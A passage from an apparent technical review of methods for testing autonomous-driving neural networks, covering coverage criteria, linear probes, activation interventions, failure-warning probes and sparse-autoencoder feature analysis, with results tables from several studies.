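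On 2,186 test images, the network tended to be less accurate on more surprising images. The rank correlation between surprise and accuracy was −0.72 for road, −0.61 for road markings, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes. The most surprising images showed complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night. The researchers then used images that already had labels to simulate labelling only the more surprising half. Fewer than 5% of the skipped images had a serious error in vehicles, lanes or road markings. They counted an error as serious if the overlap between the network's region and the true one was less than half of their combined area.

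That trade-off is good for routine evaluation during development. It is riskier as safety evidence, because the remaining errors are on images the network processes much like its training images. The method also selects pixels by their predicted class, so if the network labels a whole car as road, there are no "vehicle" pixels to measure, and the mistake shows up only if the "road" pixels look unusual.

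Surprise was less helpful for choosing new training data. Hyundai's engineers added either 1,675 or 5,025 images to a base set of 16,750. When they added 1,675, surprising images gave the best accuracy on vehicle bodies (0.433, against 0.425 for random images). When they added 5,025, random images were slightly ahead (0.442 against 0.439). They trained only one network on each set, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

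A tester can turn surprise into a coverage measure by dividing its range into buckets and counting how many the tests reach. As with activating more units, the question is whether filling more buckets finds more faults.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Early support for coverage came largely from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network gets them wrong. Adding such images to a test set tended to raise DeepGauge's measures, which suggested that coverage measured something important. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) offered another explanation. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that these criteria define, while natural images occupied very little of it. A tool that searches for adversarial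 examples will therefore raise coverage as it finds faults, even if coverage did not help it find them. This objection applies to *DeepXplore*, since it searches for disagreement and inactive units together.

Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards a more even spread of activations, which usually raises coverage. They varied the weight of this term to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, including DAVE2 and a variant of it. For each network, algorithm and threshold, they checked whether test sets with higher coverage also found more faults, contained more realistic images, and produced a more even mix of outputs. They counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

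| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even mix of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

For DAVE2 under one of the algorithms, the correlation between coverage and faults found ranged from 0.30 at a threshold of 0 to −0.45 at a threshold of 0.5. A tester could therefore have concluded that coverage helps or hurts depending on the threshold, which has no agreed value. The clearest decline was in realism. At a threshold of 0.2, the same algorithm produced less realistic road images as coverage rose, and the correlation between coverage and distance from real images was 0.97 for one steering network and 0.78 for the other.

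The outputs are uneven because some kinds of input activate more units than others, so a search for coverage tends to favor them. When Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage by about 40% on a balanced set of handwritten digits, the network classified 45% of the resulting images as an 8.

The design exaggerates the case against coverage because the extra term competes with the search for faults. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. Some of the negative correlations may simply result from this competition. They do not show that a varied set of ordinary road images with high coverage would find fewer faults than a narrow set. Harel-Canada and colleagues themselves say that coverage is not useless, but warn against making it the goal of test generation.

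Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* by retraining networks on tests generated with DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks' quality did not rise along with coverage, and DeepHunter was less effective than a standard gradient-based attack that ignores coverage.

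Counting units one by one is also likely to give weak results because the count doesn't distinguish units activated together from units activated separately. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a network with one unit for vehicles and another for stop signs. A single image containing both gives full coverage, but the tester hasn't seen how the network responds to either alone. The same would happen at the red light described earlier. If one unit responds to the light and another to the brake lights ahead, ordinary recordings will activate both, and the test that separates the two cues will add nothing to the count. Real units are even harder to interpret because many respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

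### Replies and newer measures

Defenders of neuron coverage can point out that code coverage has a similar weakness. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research on conventional software that found no strong link between code coverage and the faults a test set finds, but testers still use it to spot untested code. For networks, Yan and colleagues (2020, a different Yan) found that structural criteria and other kinds of criteria complement each other, and identified situations in which existing measures are useful.

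Another reply is that the early measures were too crude. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a good criterion and proposed one, NLC, that met them all. NLC uses no threshold. It measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together, then adds up the results across layers. It did better than the older criteria in their experiments.

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that NLC is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests produce activations of +10 and −10 in a unit, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, at +5 and −5, reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original tests. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Over 20 random orders of the same images, the value varied by up to 10.42%. The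 last layer also supplied more than 89% of the total, so the other layers had little effect on it. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

In the same review, Kim and colleagues (2026) question how researchers have judged coverage in general. Most studies use adversarial examples as their faults, but developers also worry about mistakes in training code, badly chosen settings and ordinary images that the network gets wrong. A test set of only rare cases may find many faults and still have low coverage, so Kim and colleagues see no reason to expect coverage to closely match the number of faults found. They recommend testing coverage measures on networks with deliberately planted faults. In a small trial with 101 faulty networks, 10,000 ordinary images exposed 44 of them, and a set of slightly altered images that Yuan and colleagues had assumed to be weaker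 exposed 46.

Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing published since 2017, and they still list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Kim and colleagues (2026) note that no comprehensive collection of real network faults exists yet. The evidence is even weaker for driving, because the steering experiments above did not test whether higher coverage finds more crashes in closed-loop driving. They scored networks on recorded images, where a fault is a wrong steering angle.

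Until someone does, it is safest to use coverage only to find ideas for further tests. Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest reporting it separately for each layer, as ordinary coverage tools do for each file. If a tester finds that night-time images activate a group of units that no other test has activated, that is a reason to collect more night-time images. To learn what those units represent, the tester needs a method that connects activations to facts about the road.

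## Can a tester read predictions and plans out of hidden layers?

A tester can only partly read predictions and plans out of hidden layers. One way is to train a linear probe to read facts from a network's activations. In the driving networks studied so far, probes read the network's own plan fairly well but the future positions of other vehicles poorly. Probes can also warn of some failures about a second ahead. Few experiments on driving networks have tested whether the network uses the information a probe reads.

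### How a linear probe works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a hidden layer responds differently to red and green lights, and the designers built no output for this. The tester takes five steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint, which is a point inside the network such as the output of one layer, and record the activations there for many frames.
2. Label each frame "red" or "not red". A simulator supplies these labels for free, but real recordings may need people to add them.
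3. Train a simple readout to predict the label from the activations, leaving the network itself unchanged.
4. Test the readout on drives that played no part in its training. Holding out single frames isn't enough, because neighboring frames are nearly identical.
5. Train the same kind of readout on the network's raw input and compare the two.

For a yes-or-no fact, the readout is usually

probability of "red" = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*)

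Here the *a*'s are activations, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, if the weights are 3 and −2 and the constant is −1, a frame with activations of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a total of 1.5, which σ converts to a probability of 82%. A frame with activations of 0.2 and 0.6 gives a total of −1.6 and a probability of 17%.

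The readout has to be simple. A large second network could work out the color of the light by itself, so its success would reveal little about the network under test.

The comparison with the raw input matters because the same information may be readable directly from the input. If a network receives the position and speed of every nearby car as numbers, a linear formula can estimate where each car will be one second later, so finding that estimate in a hidden layer doesn't show that the network learned to make it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore calls a representation "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the same fact from the input.

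### Probes that succeed or fail for the wrong reason

A linear probe may have thousands of weights, enough to fit patterns that mean nothing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes control tasks to measure this. The tester replaces the real labels with random ones, for example by giving each distinct word in a text a random part of speech, and trains the same probe again. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 92% on real labels and 55% on random ones has a selectivity of 37 points. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, the tester can't tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant features.

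Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels, can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks are based on the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels, but they do help when they identify each word.

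A stricter control shuffles the real labels among similar cases. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models, shuffling labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. A probe that only detects the position should then do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A tester of driving networks could shuffle labels among frames from the same junction, to rule out a probe that only detects the junction.

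A failed probe is also weak evidence that a layer lacks the information. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, probed a network that generates highway maneuvers for testing driver-assistance systems. It learned from about 44,600 real maneuvers to compress each one into ten numbers and expand these back into a path with speeds. At the first layer of the expanding half, a linear probe read the starting speed with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In a middle layer R² fell below zero, and at the end it was 0.98 again. The middle layer must still have carried the speed, because the later layers had no other source for it.

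Mammen and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold the speed in a form that linear probes can't read. But they also report that a linear probe recovered the complete maneuver, including speeds, from every layer with an R² of at least 0.99. These results are hard to reconcile, so the dip in the middle layers may come partly from how they fitted the probes.

The baseline was principal component analysis, a standard statistical compression of the same data. The best single number in the network predicted the starting position across the road better than the best component did (R² of 0.76 against 0.68), but it predicted the change in speed worse (0.50 against 0.77). Without the baseline, the network would have appeared to have learned both.

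### From reading a fact to testing its use

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the activations contain a fact. The network can still compute its output from other units. In WA-JEPA, for example, the activations changed with the route command, but the plan hardly turned.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, found similar gaps in six small models that answer questions about images, one of them adapted to driving. They used the CARLA simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was there. Linear probes could read whether an object was present from the middle of the vision layers through to the last layer. Which way the object faced was much harder to read, and readability dropped quickly as the object got farther away.

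In some cases the probe read the fact correctly but the model still answered the question wrongly. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. In a perceptual failure, a linear probe cannot read the fact from the last layer. The distinction helps a tester locate a fault, because a perceptual failure points to the vision layers or the connection after them, while a cognitive failure points to how the model links visual information to language.

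To test whether a network uses a fact, such as the color of a traffic light, the tester has to change the activations and see whether the driving changes. A probe for red lights has one weight per activation, and adding a multiple of these weights to the activations raises the probe's confidence that the light is red. If the car then brakes at a green light, the later layers respond to the direction given by the weights. The tester should also push the activations equally far in a random direction, because any large disturbance might change the driving.

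Mammen and colleagues tried this on their scenario generator. Changing the number most closely tied to speed changed the generated vehicle's speed, but not proportionally.

### Do driving networks predict other cars?

The fullest study of this kind on driving networks is by Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026). In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, they asked whether networks that drive well also predict what the vehicles around them will do. They probed three networks:

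- A behavior-cloning network, which learned to imitate recorded drivers.
- A reinforcement-learning network, which learned by trial and error in a simulator.
- SMART, a published network that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. It has no car of its own, so the researchers picked one vehicle per scene to play that role and treated its nearest neighbor as the other vehicle.

All of the networks receive numbers that describe the vehicles and the road, not camera images. The data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings with ten steps per second. For the first two networks, the researchers left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which their simulator could not handle, and kept about 90,000 of more than 400,000 scenes. The results for these two networks therefore do not cover red lights.

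They divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid and trained linear probes to predict which of the 64 cells another vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. The score was F1, which combines how many of the probe's predictions for a cell are right with how many of the true cases it finds. They averaged it over the cells, so that frequently occupied cells would not dominate. The table gives the gain over a probe on the raw input, in percentage points:

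| Training scenes | Behavior cloning, 1 s ahead | Behavior cloning, 4 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 1 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | not trained | not trained |

For behavior cloning, the gain at one second rose as the number of scenes increased to 10,000 and then leveled off, much like its driving quality. For reinforcement learning, the gain rose early and then fell, although driving kept improving. With 10,000 scenes, the reinforcement learning network's activations were slightly less informative than the raw input about positions four seconds ahead. Jeon and colleagues found that this network increasingly emphasized its own plan. SMART's gain at one second was similar to behavior cloning's with 80,000 scenes, but SMART's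 gain held steady at longer intervals.

For behavior cloning, the probe's F1 score for future position stayed below 10% for other vehicles but exceeded 50% for the car itself. The score for other vehicles is too low to support a test assertion such as "by now the network expects the car on the left to cut in", because most failures of the assertion would come from the probe's own errors.

With more training data, the gain grew for vehicles that would be close to the car a second later, so the networks had become better at ignoring distant traffic. But among nearby vehicles, the activations did not clearly favor approaching ones over those moving away.

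Next the researchers removed random shares of the other vehicles from 10,000 scenes. When the car was alone, it left the road more often and made less progress toward its goal, even though an empty road should be easier to drive. More training data reduced the problem. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks partly depend on other vehicles spuriously, probably because the recordings rarely show a car driving alone. The test can't rule out the simpler explanation that networks tend to do worse on any unfamiliar input.

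They then examined drives that ended in a collision. For each cell, they compared the probe's probability shortly before the crash with that cell's average over whole drives. At four, three and two seconds before impact, the signal in the behavior-cloning network was weak and spread out. The cells around the colliding vehicle stood out only in the last second (ten steps), in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 meters. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern but crashed so rarely that many cells had too few cases to analyze.

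This fits the idea that the networks represent the dangerous vehicle too late, but the sample includes only crashes. If a network represents a vehicle early and avoids it, the case never enters the analysis. Comparing the crashes with near misses would show whether an early signal is associated with avoiding a crash.

### Moving a predicted car into the planned path

Jeon and colleagues also tested whether the predictions affect the plan. They took the activations that represent one other vehicle at an early layer and pushed them toward a chosen cell:

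*g*′ = *g* + (*α* ÷ |*S*|) × Σ *w*ₛ

Here *g* is the vehicle's list of 128 activations, *w*ₛ is the list of probe weights for the chosen cell at time *s*, |*S*| is the number of future times used (such as one to four seconds ahead), and *α* sets the strength of the push. With only two activations, 0.4 and 0.1, and probe weights averaging 0.5 and −0.2 over those times, a push with *α* = 2 would change the activations to 1.4 and −0.3. The later layers then ran on the altered activations, and a second probe read where the car itself now planned to go.

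In "adaptiveness" cases, the researchers moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path and checked whether the plan changed to avoid it. In "recovery" cases, they replaced a wrong prediction with the right one and checked whether the plan improved. They labeled 100 scenes for each network and dropped unsuitable ones, such as those with only one vehicle.

| Network | Adaptiveness | Recovery | All cases with a changed plan |
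|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan changed as intended in slightly more than 60% of cases for each network. The behavior cloning network changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for speeding up, even when the researchers moved the vehicle in front farther ahead. A tester could investigate this weakness further in simulation.

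The counts are harder to interpret than they look, because they have no control. The appendix shows a few examples in which the researchers pushed the activations toward a random cell, and the plan stayed the same in some and became a zigzag in another. But they give no counts for random pushes, so it is unclear how many of the 36, 37 and 40 changes would also have happened with a random push. Manalu and colleagues used paraphrases as a control when they edited written reasoning.

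Jeon and colleagues also chose and labeled the scenes by hand, and their collision analysis uses coarse cells, each 12.5 meters or about three lanes wide, so a planned lane change can stay within one cell. Most importantly, they measured the outcome with a probe. They did not report whether the steering and speed commands changed or whether the car then avoided more crashes in the simulator. Their results are reasonable evidence that information about other vehicles flows into the representation of the plan, but not yet that correcting a prediction makes the driving safer.

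### Warning of a failure before it happens

A warning system has to predict failures reliably on new roads, but it doesn't have to show that the network uses a given fact. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a warning system for three end-to-end models: DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. These models hold separate activations for each nearby road user (actor), the car's own motion and plan (ego), and each piece of the road map.

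The system trains one linear probe for each of these three sources. In every frame, the probes give each road user, plan element and map element a risk score, and the system combines the scores:

risk = σ(*τ* log((1 ÷ *N*) × Σ exp(*ℓ*ₙ ÷ *τ*)))

Here *ℓ*ₙ is the score of item *n*, *N* is the number of items, and *τ* controls how much the highest scores dominate. The researchers set *τ* to 1. If three items score −3, −3 and 2, their average is −1.3, which would hide the danger. The formula gives 0.9 before the final step and a risk of 71% after it.

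The training label indicates whether a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route follows within two seconds. Liang and colleagues ran the models on 220 simulated routes from Bench2Drive, using 132 to train the probes, 44 to choose settings and 44 for testing. The strongest of their three baselines, temporal consistency, does not use activations and measures how much the model's recent plans and commands change over time.

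| Driving model | Warning system | Ranking score | Failures with a warning | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Probes | 0.833 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | Probes | 0.868 | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | Probes | 0.853 | 71.3% | 1.23 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 72.3% | 1.16 s |

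The ranking score (ROC-AUC) is the chance that a frame shortly before a failure gets a higher risk score than a frame with no failure ahead. Missed failures count as zero warning time. The probes ranked frames better for all three models, but they caught clearly more failures only for UniAD.

These figures allow false alarms in up to 5% of the frames with no failure ahead. At the simulator's 20 frames per second, that is up to one false alarm per second on average, though they probably come in clusters. A car could not brake at each of them, but this rate is much easier to accept for a tester picking out suspicious moments in thousands of hours of simulation.

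Liang and colleagues set those alarm thresholds on the test routes themselves, which nobody can do in advance on a real road. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the system warned of 69% to 72% of failures on 220 new Bench2Drive routes, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% to 6.4%. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, it warned of 50% to 68% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 2.8% to 5.6%. The probes worked fairly well on new simulated routes, but no one has tried them on real ones.

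The comparison doesn't include a probe on the raw input, which might have changed the conclusion. The warnings depended mostly on the activations for the car's own motion and plan. When the researchers deleted these from the system trained for DriveTransformer, the share of failures with a warning on the new Bench2Drive routes fell from 68% to 41%, while deleting the map activations made almost no difference. The car's speed and the sharpness of its planned turn might predict many of the same failures without any access to hidden layers.

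### Judging a path before the planner has finished it

In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), Zhang, Leng and colleagues used probes to choose between plans. Diffusion planners start from random noise and refine it into a path over several steps. Different noise leads to different paths for the same scene, some much better than others. The researchers had three planners generate 16 paths per scene and trained linear probes to predict the quality of each finished path from the activations of the first step.

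They subtracted each scene's average from both the activations and the quality. Otherwise a probe could have scored well just by telling easy scenes from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing a path. For Alpamayo 1.5, they measured quality as the average distance from the recorded path, where lower is better. For ReCogDrive-IL and HDP, they used a score of up to 100 that covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

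| How the path was chosen | Alpamayo, one camera | Alpamayo, four cameras | ReCogDrive-IL | HDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.76 m | 1.98 m | 86.07 | 88.61 |
| Linear probe on the initial noise | 3.79 m | 2.09 m | 86.46 | 88.66 |
| Linear probe on the first step | 3.09 m | 1.72 m | 87.11 | 89.11 |
| Finished path closest to the average of all 16 | 3.21 m | 1.65 m | 86.26 | 88.66 |
| Best of the 16, known afterwards | 1.67 m | 0.68 m | 90.09 | 90.87 |

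The first-step probe beat a random choice every time. When the researchers shuffled the quality labels among the paths of each scene, the paths chosen for Alpamayo were worse than random ones, by 4.0% with one camera and 6.7% with four. This control is convincing because it removes only the link between activations and quality.

The initial noise is the raw-input baseline. For Alpamayo, a linear probe on the noise was useless, but a nonlinear one reached 3.26 and 1.73 meters, and its four-camera result nearly matched that of the first-step probe. Much of the information about which path would turn out well may already have been in the noise, with the planner's first step making it easier to read. For the other two planners, probing the first step had a clearer advantage over probing the noise.

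The probe can also choose well without judging every path well. For ReCogDrive-IL, it put only 48.7% of pairs in the right order, slightly worse than guessing, but its choices were still better than random. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it separates clearly good paths from clearly bad ones but confuses those that are nearly equal. A tester should therefore not treat the probe's score for a single path as conclusive.

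The probe saves time because Alpamayo can drop most paths after one step. Each path needs ten steps, so finishing all 16 takes 160, while running one step for each and finishing only the chosen path takes 25. In closed-loop tests of Alpamayo, with eight paths to choose from and 300 runs per setting, the car made more progress and left the road less often when the probe chose the path than when the choice was random. The collision rate was 13.7% with the probe and 13.3% with random choice when the car used one camera, and 4.7% and 4.0% when it used four. These differences amount to one run and two runs, so the test doesn't show an effect on collisions either way.

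Zhang and colleagues add that the planner may not estimate or use the quality that their probes read. All these probes also depend on labels chosen in advance. If a network relies on a cue that nobody thought to label, such as a shadow that often appears beside parked trucks, no one will train a probe for it. Sparse autoencoders, which sort activations into features without labels, are an attempt to find such cues.

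## Can hidden activations be split into features that a tester can name and switch off?

Sparse autoencoders can split a driving network's activations into features. Testers have named some of these features and switched off others, but so far they have rarely done both to the same feature. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026), the most detailed study of this kind, named features that respond to cars ahead and to yellow road markings, and found two likely faults. It did not name the three features whose removal raised the driving score.

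### Why single units are hard to name

Suppose a layer has two units. A red light produces activations of 0.9 and 0.1, and the shadow of a tree across the road produces 0.8 and 0.6. A tester who watches only the first unit sees a high value both times and can't say what it stands for, but can tell the scenes apart by looking at both units.

A polysemantic unit is one that responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern across many units. The patterns overlap, but this causes little interference as long as only a few features are present at once.

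Some single units have clear meanings. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for such units in robot controllers built on language models. In certain layers of these models, each unit makes some words more likely, and those words suggest a name for it. Turning up units for "fast" made a simulated robot arm move an average of 27.73% farther than turning up units for "slow". A driving network without a language model has no vocabulary, so its units can't be named this way.

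### Rules that combine several units

Feature-guided analysis, proposed in 2023, describes each feature of an image by a combination of units. It records the network's activations on images with labels such as "pedestrian present", then trains a decision tree to sort the images using yes-or-no tests on single units. Each branch that ends with only one kind of image becomes a rule. In an example from *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025), the feature is present if one unit's activation is at most 0.68 and another's is at most 0.34.

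The purpose was to connect activations to requirements. A requirement such as "if a pedestrian is present, the detector must report one" refers to no units, so a tool can't check it inside the network. Replacing "a pedestrian is present" with the rule turns the requirement into a condition on activations. A verification tool can then try to prove the requirement, or a monitor can check for violations while the car drives.

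The rules were not accurate enough for that. Formica and colleagues reprint the original results for YOLOv4-Tiny, an object detector trained on street images:

| Fact | Conditions in the rule | Correct when the rule applied | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 25 | 70% | 35% |
| Pedestrian moving | 21 | 72% | 29% |
| Vehicle present | 20 | 91% | 59% |
| Vehicle parked | 10 | 71% | 20% |

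The 91% figure may be less impressive than it looks, because most street images contain a vehicle. Formica and colleagues could not repeat the driving experiment because the original code and trained detector were not available, and nobody else has repeated it. They wrote their own version and tried it on handwritten digits and images of lymphoma tissue. The rules were correct more than 99% of the time but found only 60% of cases for digits and 46% for tissue. A follow-up paper, *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026), combined the ten best rules for each fact. This raised the share of cases found by 26% for digits and 31% for tissue, with almost no loss of accuracy.

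Like a linear probe, the method finds only facts that someone has labeled.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that a tester trains on activations from the driving network, which stays unchanged. The SAE learns a dictionary with one entry per feature, and each entry is a pattern across the units of the layer. For each new set of activations it does the following:

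1. The encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary.
2. The top-*k* rule keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its dictionary entry and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction of the original activations.

In symbols, with *a* for the activations, *z* for the strengths and *d* for the dictionary entries:

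*z* = top-*k*(*W a*)

*â* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

reconstruction loss = Σ (*a* − *â*)²

Training adjusts the encoder weights *W* and the dictionary to reduce the loss. In the two-unit example, suppose the dictionary entries are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the encoder uses these same entries as its weights, and *k* is 1. The tree shadow (0.8, 0.6) then produces strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0. Keeping only the third reconstructs the activations exactly. The red light (0.9, 0.1) produces 0.9, 0.1 and 0.78. Keeping only the first gives a reconstruction of (0.9, 0), with a loss of 0.01. The first unit was high in both scenes, but each scene now activates a different feature.

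The SAE can use only a few features at a time, so it works best when each feature matches a pattern that recurs often. The loss does not require the pattern to be one that people can name.

Some features, called dead features, never make it into the top *k*. They play no part in the reconstruction, so training doesn't improve them and they stay unused. One remedy is to add a term to the loss that pushes up the strengths of features that have been inactive for a long time.

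### How a feature gets a name

Driving researchers first used SAEs on networks that predict where vehicles will go. *Words in Motion* (2024) used them to find adjustable patterns for properties such as speed and direction. *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) trained a much larger SAE on a small version of Wayformer, which predicts the path of one vehicle at a time. Of the SAE's 49,152 features, 22,153 were dead.

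The simplest way to name a feature is to look at the inputs that activate it most. For feature 6958 of the Wayformer SAE, these inputs all showed a left turn. Another feature seemed to respond to dense traffic with pedestrians on the sidewalk. For some features, the inputs had no single property in common. One feature appeared to respond to just one traffic scenario, which suggests that the SAE had memorized that scenario.

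A feature's name is a hypothesis that the tester can check by changing the feature and watching the output. When Motzkus and colleagues turned up feature 6958, Wayformer's predictions shifted toward left turns regardless of the scene. Changing most of the other features they tried moved the predictions much less. This is good evidence that feature 6958 helps produce left-turn predictions and doesn't merely accompany them.

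To find names for features, Motzkus and Bernhard also group those that tend to be active together, so that a person can name a whole group at once. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other vehicles and a third to driving on straight roads. In addition, the two researchers remove one input at a time, such as a camera, and note which features change.

The third way is to trace a feature back to the image by relevance propagation. The method takes the score of the chosen path and works backward, dividing it among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions. At the SAE, the tester keeps only the share assigned to one feature and traces it back to the pixels. This produces a heatmap of the image areas that contributed to the score through that feature.

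Motzkus and Bernhard warn that these heatmaps can mislead. A feature may represent the layout of a whole scene, the lighting or the weather, so there is no particular spot to highlight. It may also depend on the car's speed instead of the image. For some features, the heatmap highlights everything except the object the feature responds to. In one of their two networks, the image layers also tended to produce high relevance in the middle of the picture, which could hide the real signal. They therefore treat heatmaps as additional but not sufficient evidence for a feature's name.

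### What it costs to insert an SAE

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad. Like DrivoR, both score many candidate paths and pick one. GTRS has a separate head for each part of the score, while iPad mainly predicts the total. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) reports that a combination of six versions of GTRS won a driving competition.

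The researchers put the SAE just before the layers that score the candidate paths. The network has one list of activations per path there, so a tester can compare the features of a chosen path with those of a rejected one.

They measured driving on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real drives. The planner sees a scene and outputs a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator moves the car along it. The score, called EPDMS, has two parts. Following the weights in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), one can write it as:

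EPDMS = (no at-fault collision × drivable area × driving direction × traffic lights) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) ÷ 16

Each component lies between 0 and 1. The first four multiply everything else, so a path that scores zero for leaving the drivable area gets zero overall, however much progress it makes.

Once the tester inserts the SAE, the planner works with reconstructed activations instead of the originals. Motzkus and Bernhard trained 12 SAEs on GTRS to see how much this changed. These are the five that used the plain top-*k* rule:

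| Features | *k* | Dead features | Variance explained | Match with car's own state | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 6.9% | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |

Without an SAE, GTRS scored 0.524. "Match with car's own state" is the average correlation between each known quantity (such as speed, acceleration or the route command) and the feature that follows it best.

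Motzkus and Bernhard chose the SAE with 256 features. It had no dead features, the most accurate reconstruction of the five and the best match with the car's state. Driving was better with the larger SAEs, but they spread the same information over more features, which makes each feature harder to name. They were also more likely to memorize scenes, because NAVSIM contains many scenes from the same drive.

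The table also shows that a good reconstruction does not guarantee good driving. The SAE with 128 features explained 98.1% of the variance but lowered GTRS's score by a fifth, so the remaining 1.9% must have contained information that the planner uses. The largest SAE raised the score above that of the unmodified network, even with no features switched off. Small reconstruction errors can therefore raise or lower the score, which matters when judging the suppression experiment.

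### An unused camera and a suspicious traffic-light score

When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from the input of the driving network iPad, no feature changed. They also found no measurable gradient of the prediction with respect to the rear camera's pixels, so the network had learned to drive without that camera. They suggest either leaving the camera out or changing the training so that the network has to use it, for example in lane changes where a vehicle approaching from behind matters.

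They suspect that other networks trained on NAVSIM have the same fault, but not all do. *Driving on Registers* (2026), which introduced the DrivoR model, shows a NAVSIM scene in which the scoring layers attended mainly to the rear camera. This is also worrying, because the car was crossing a junction with traffic lights.

A tester can find an unused camera without an SAE by covering the camera and checking whether the planned path changes. The second fault would be harder to find without an SAE.

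It came from tracing which features affect which parts of the score. Switching off every feature in turn and rerunning the network would take too long, so Motzkus and Bernhard first estimated the effects, a technique called attribution patching:

estimated effect = gradient of the score with respect to the feature × (feature's strength − its average strength)

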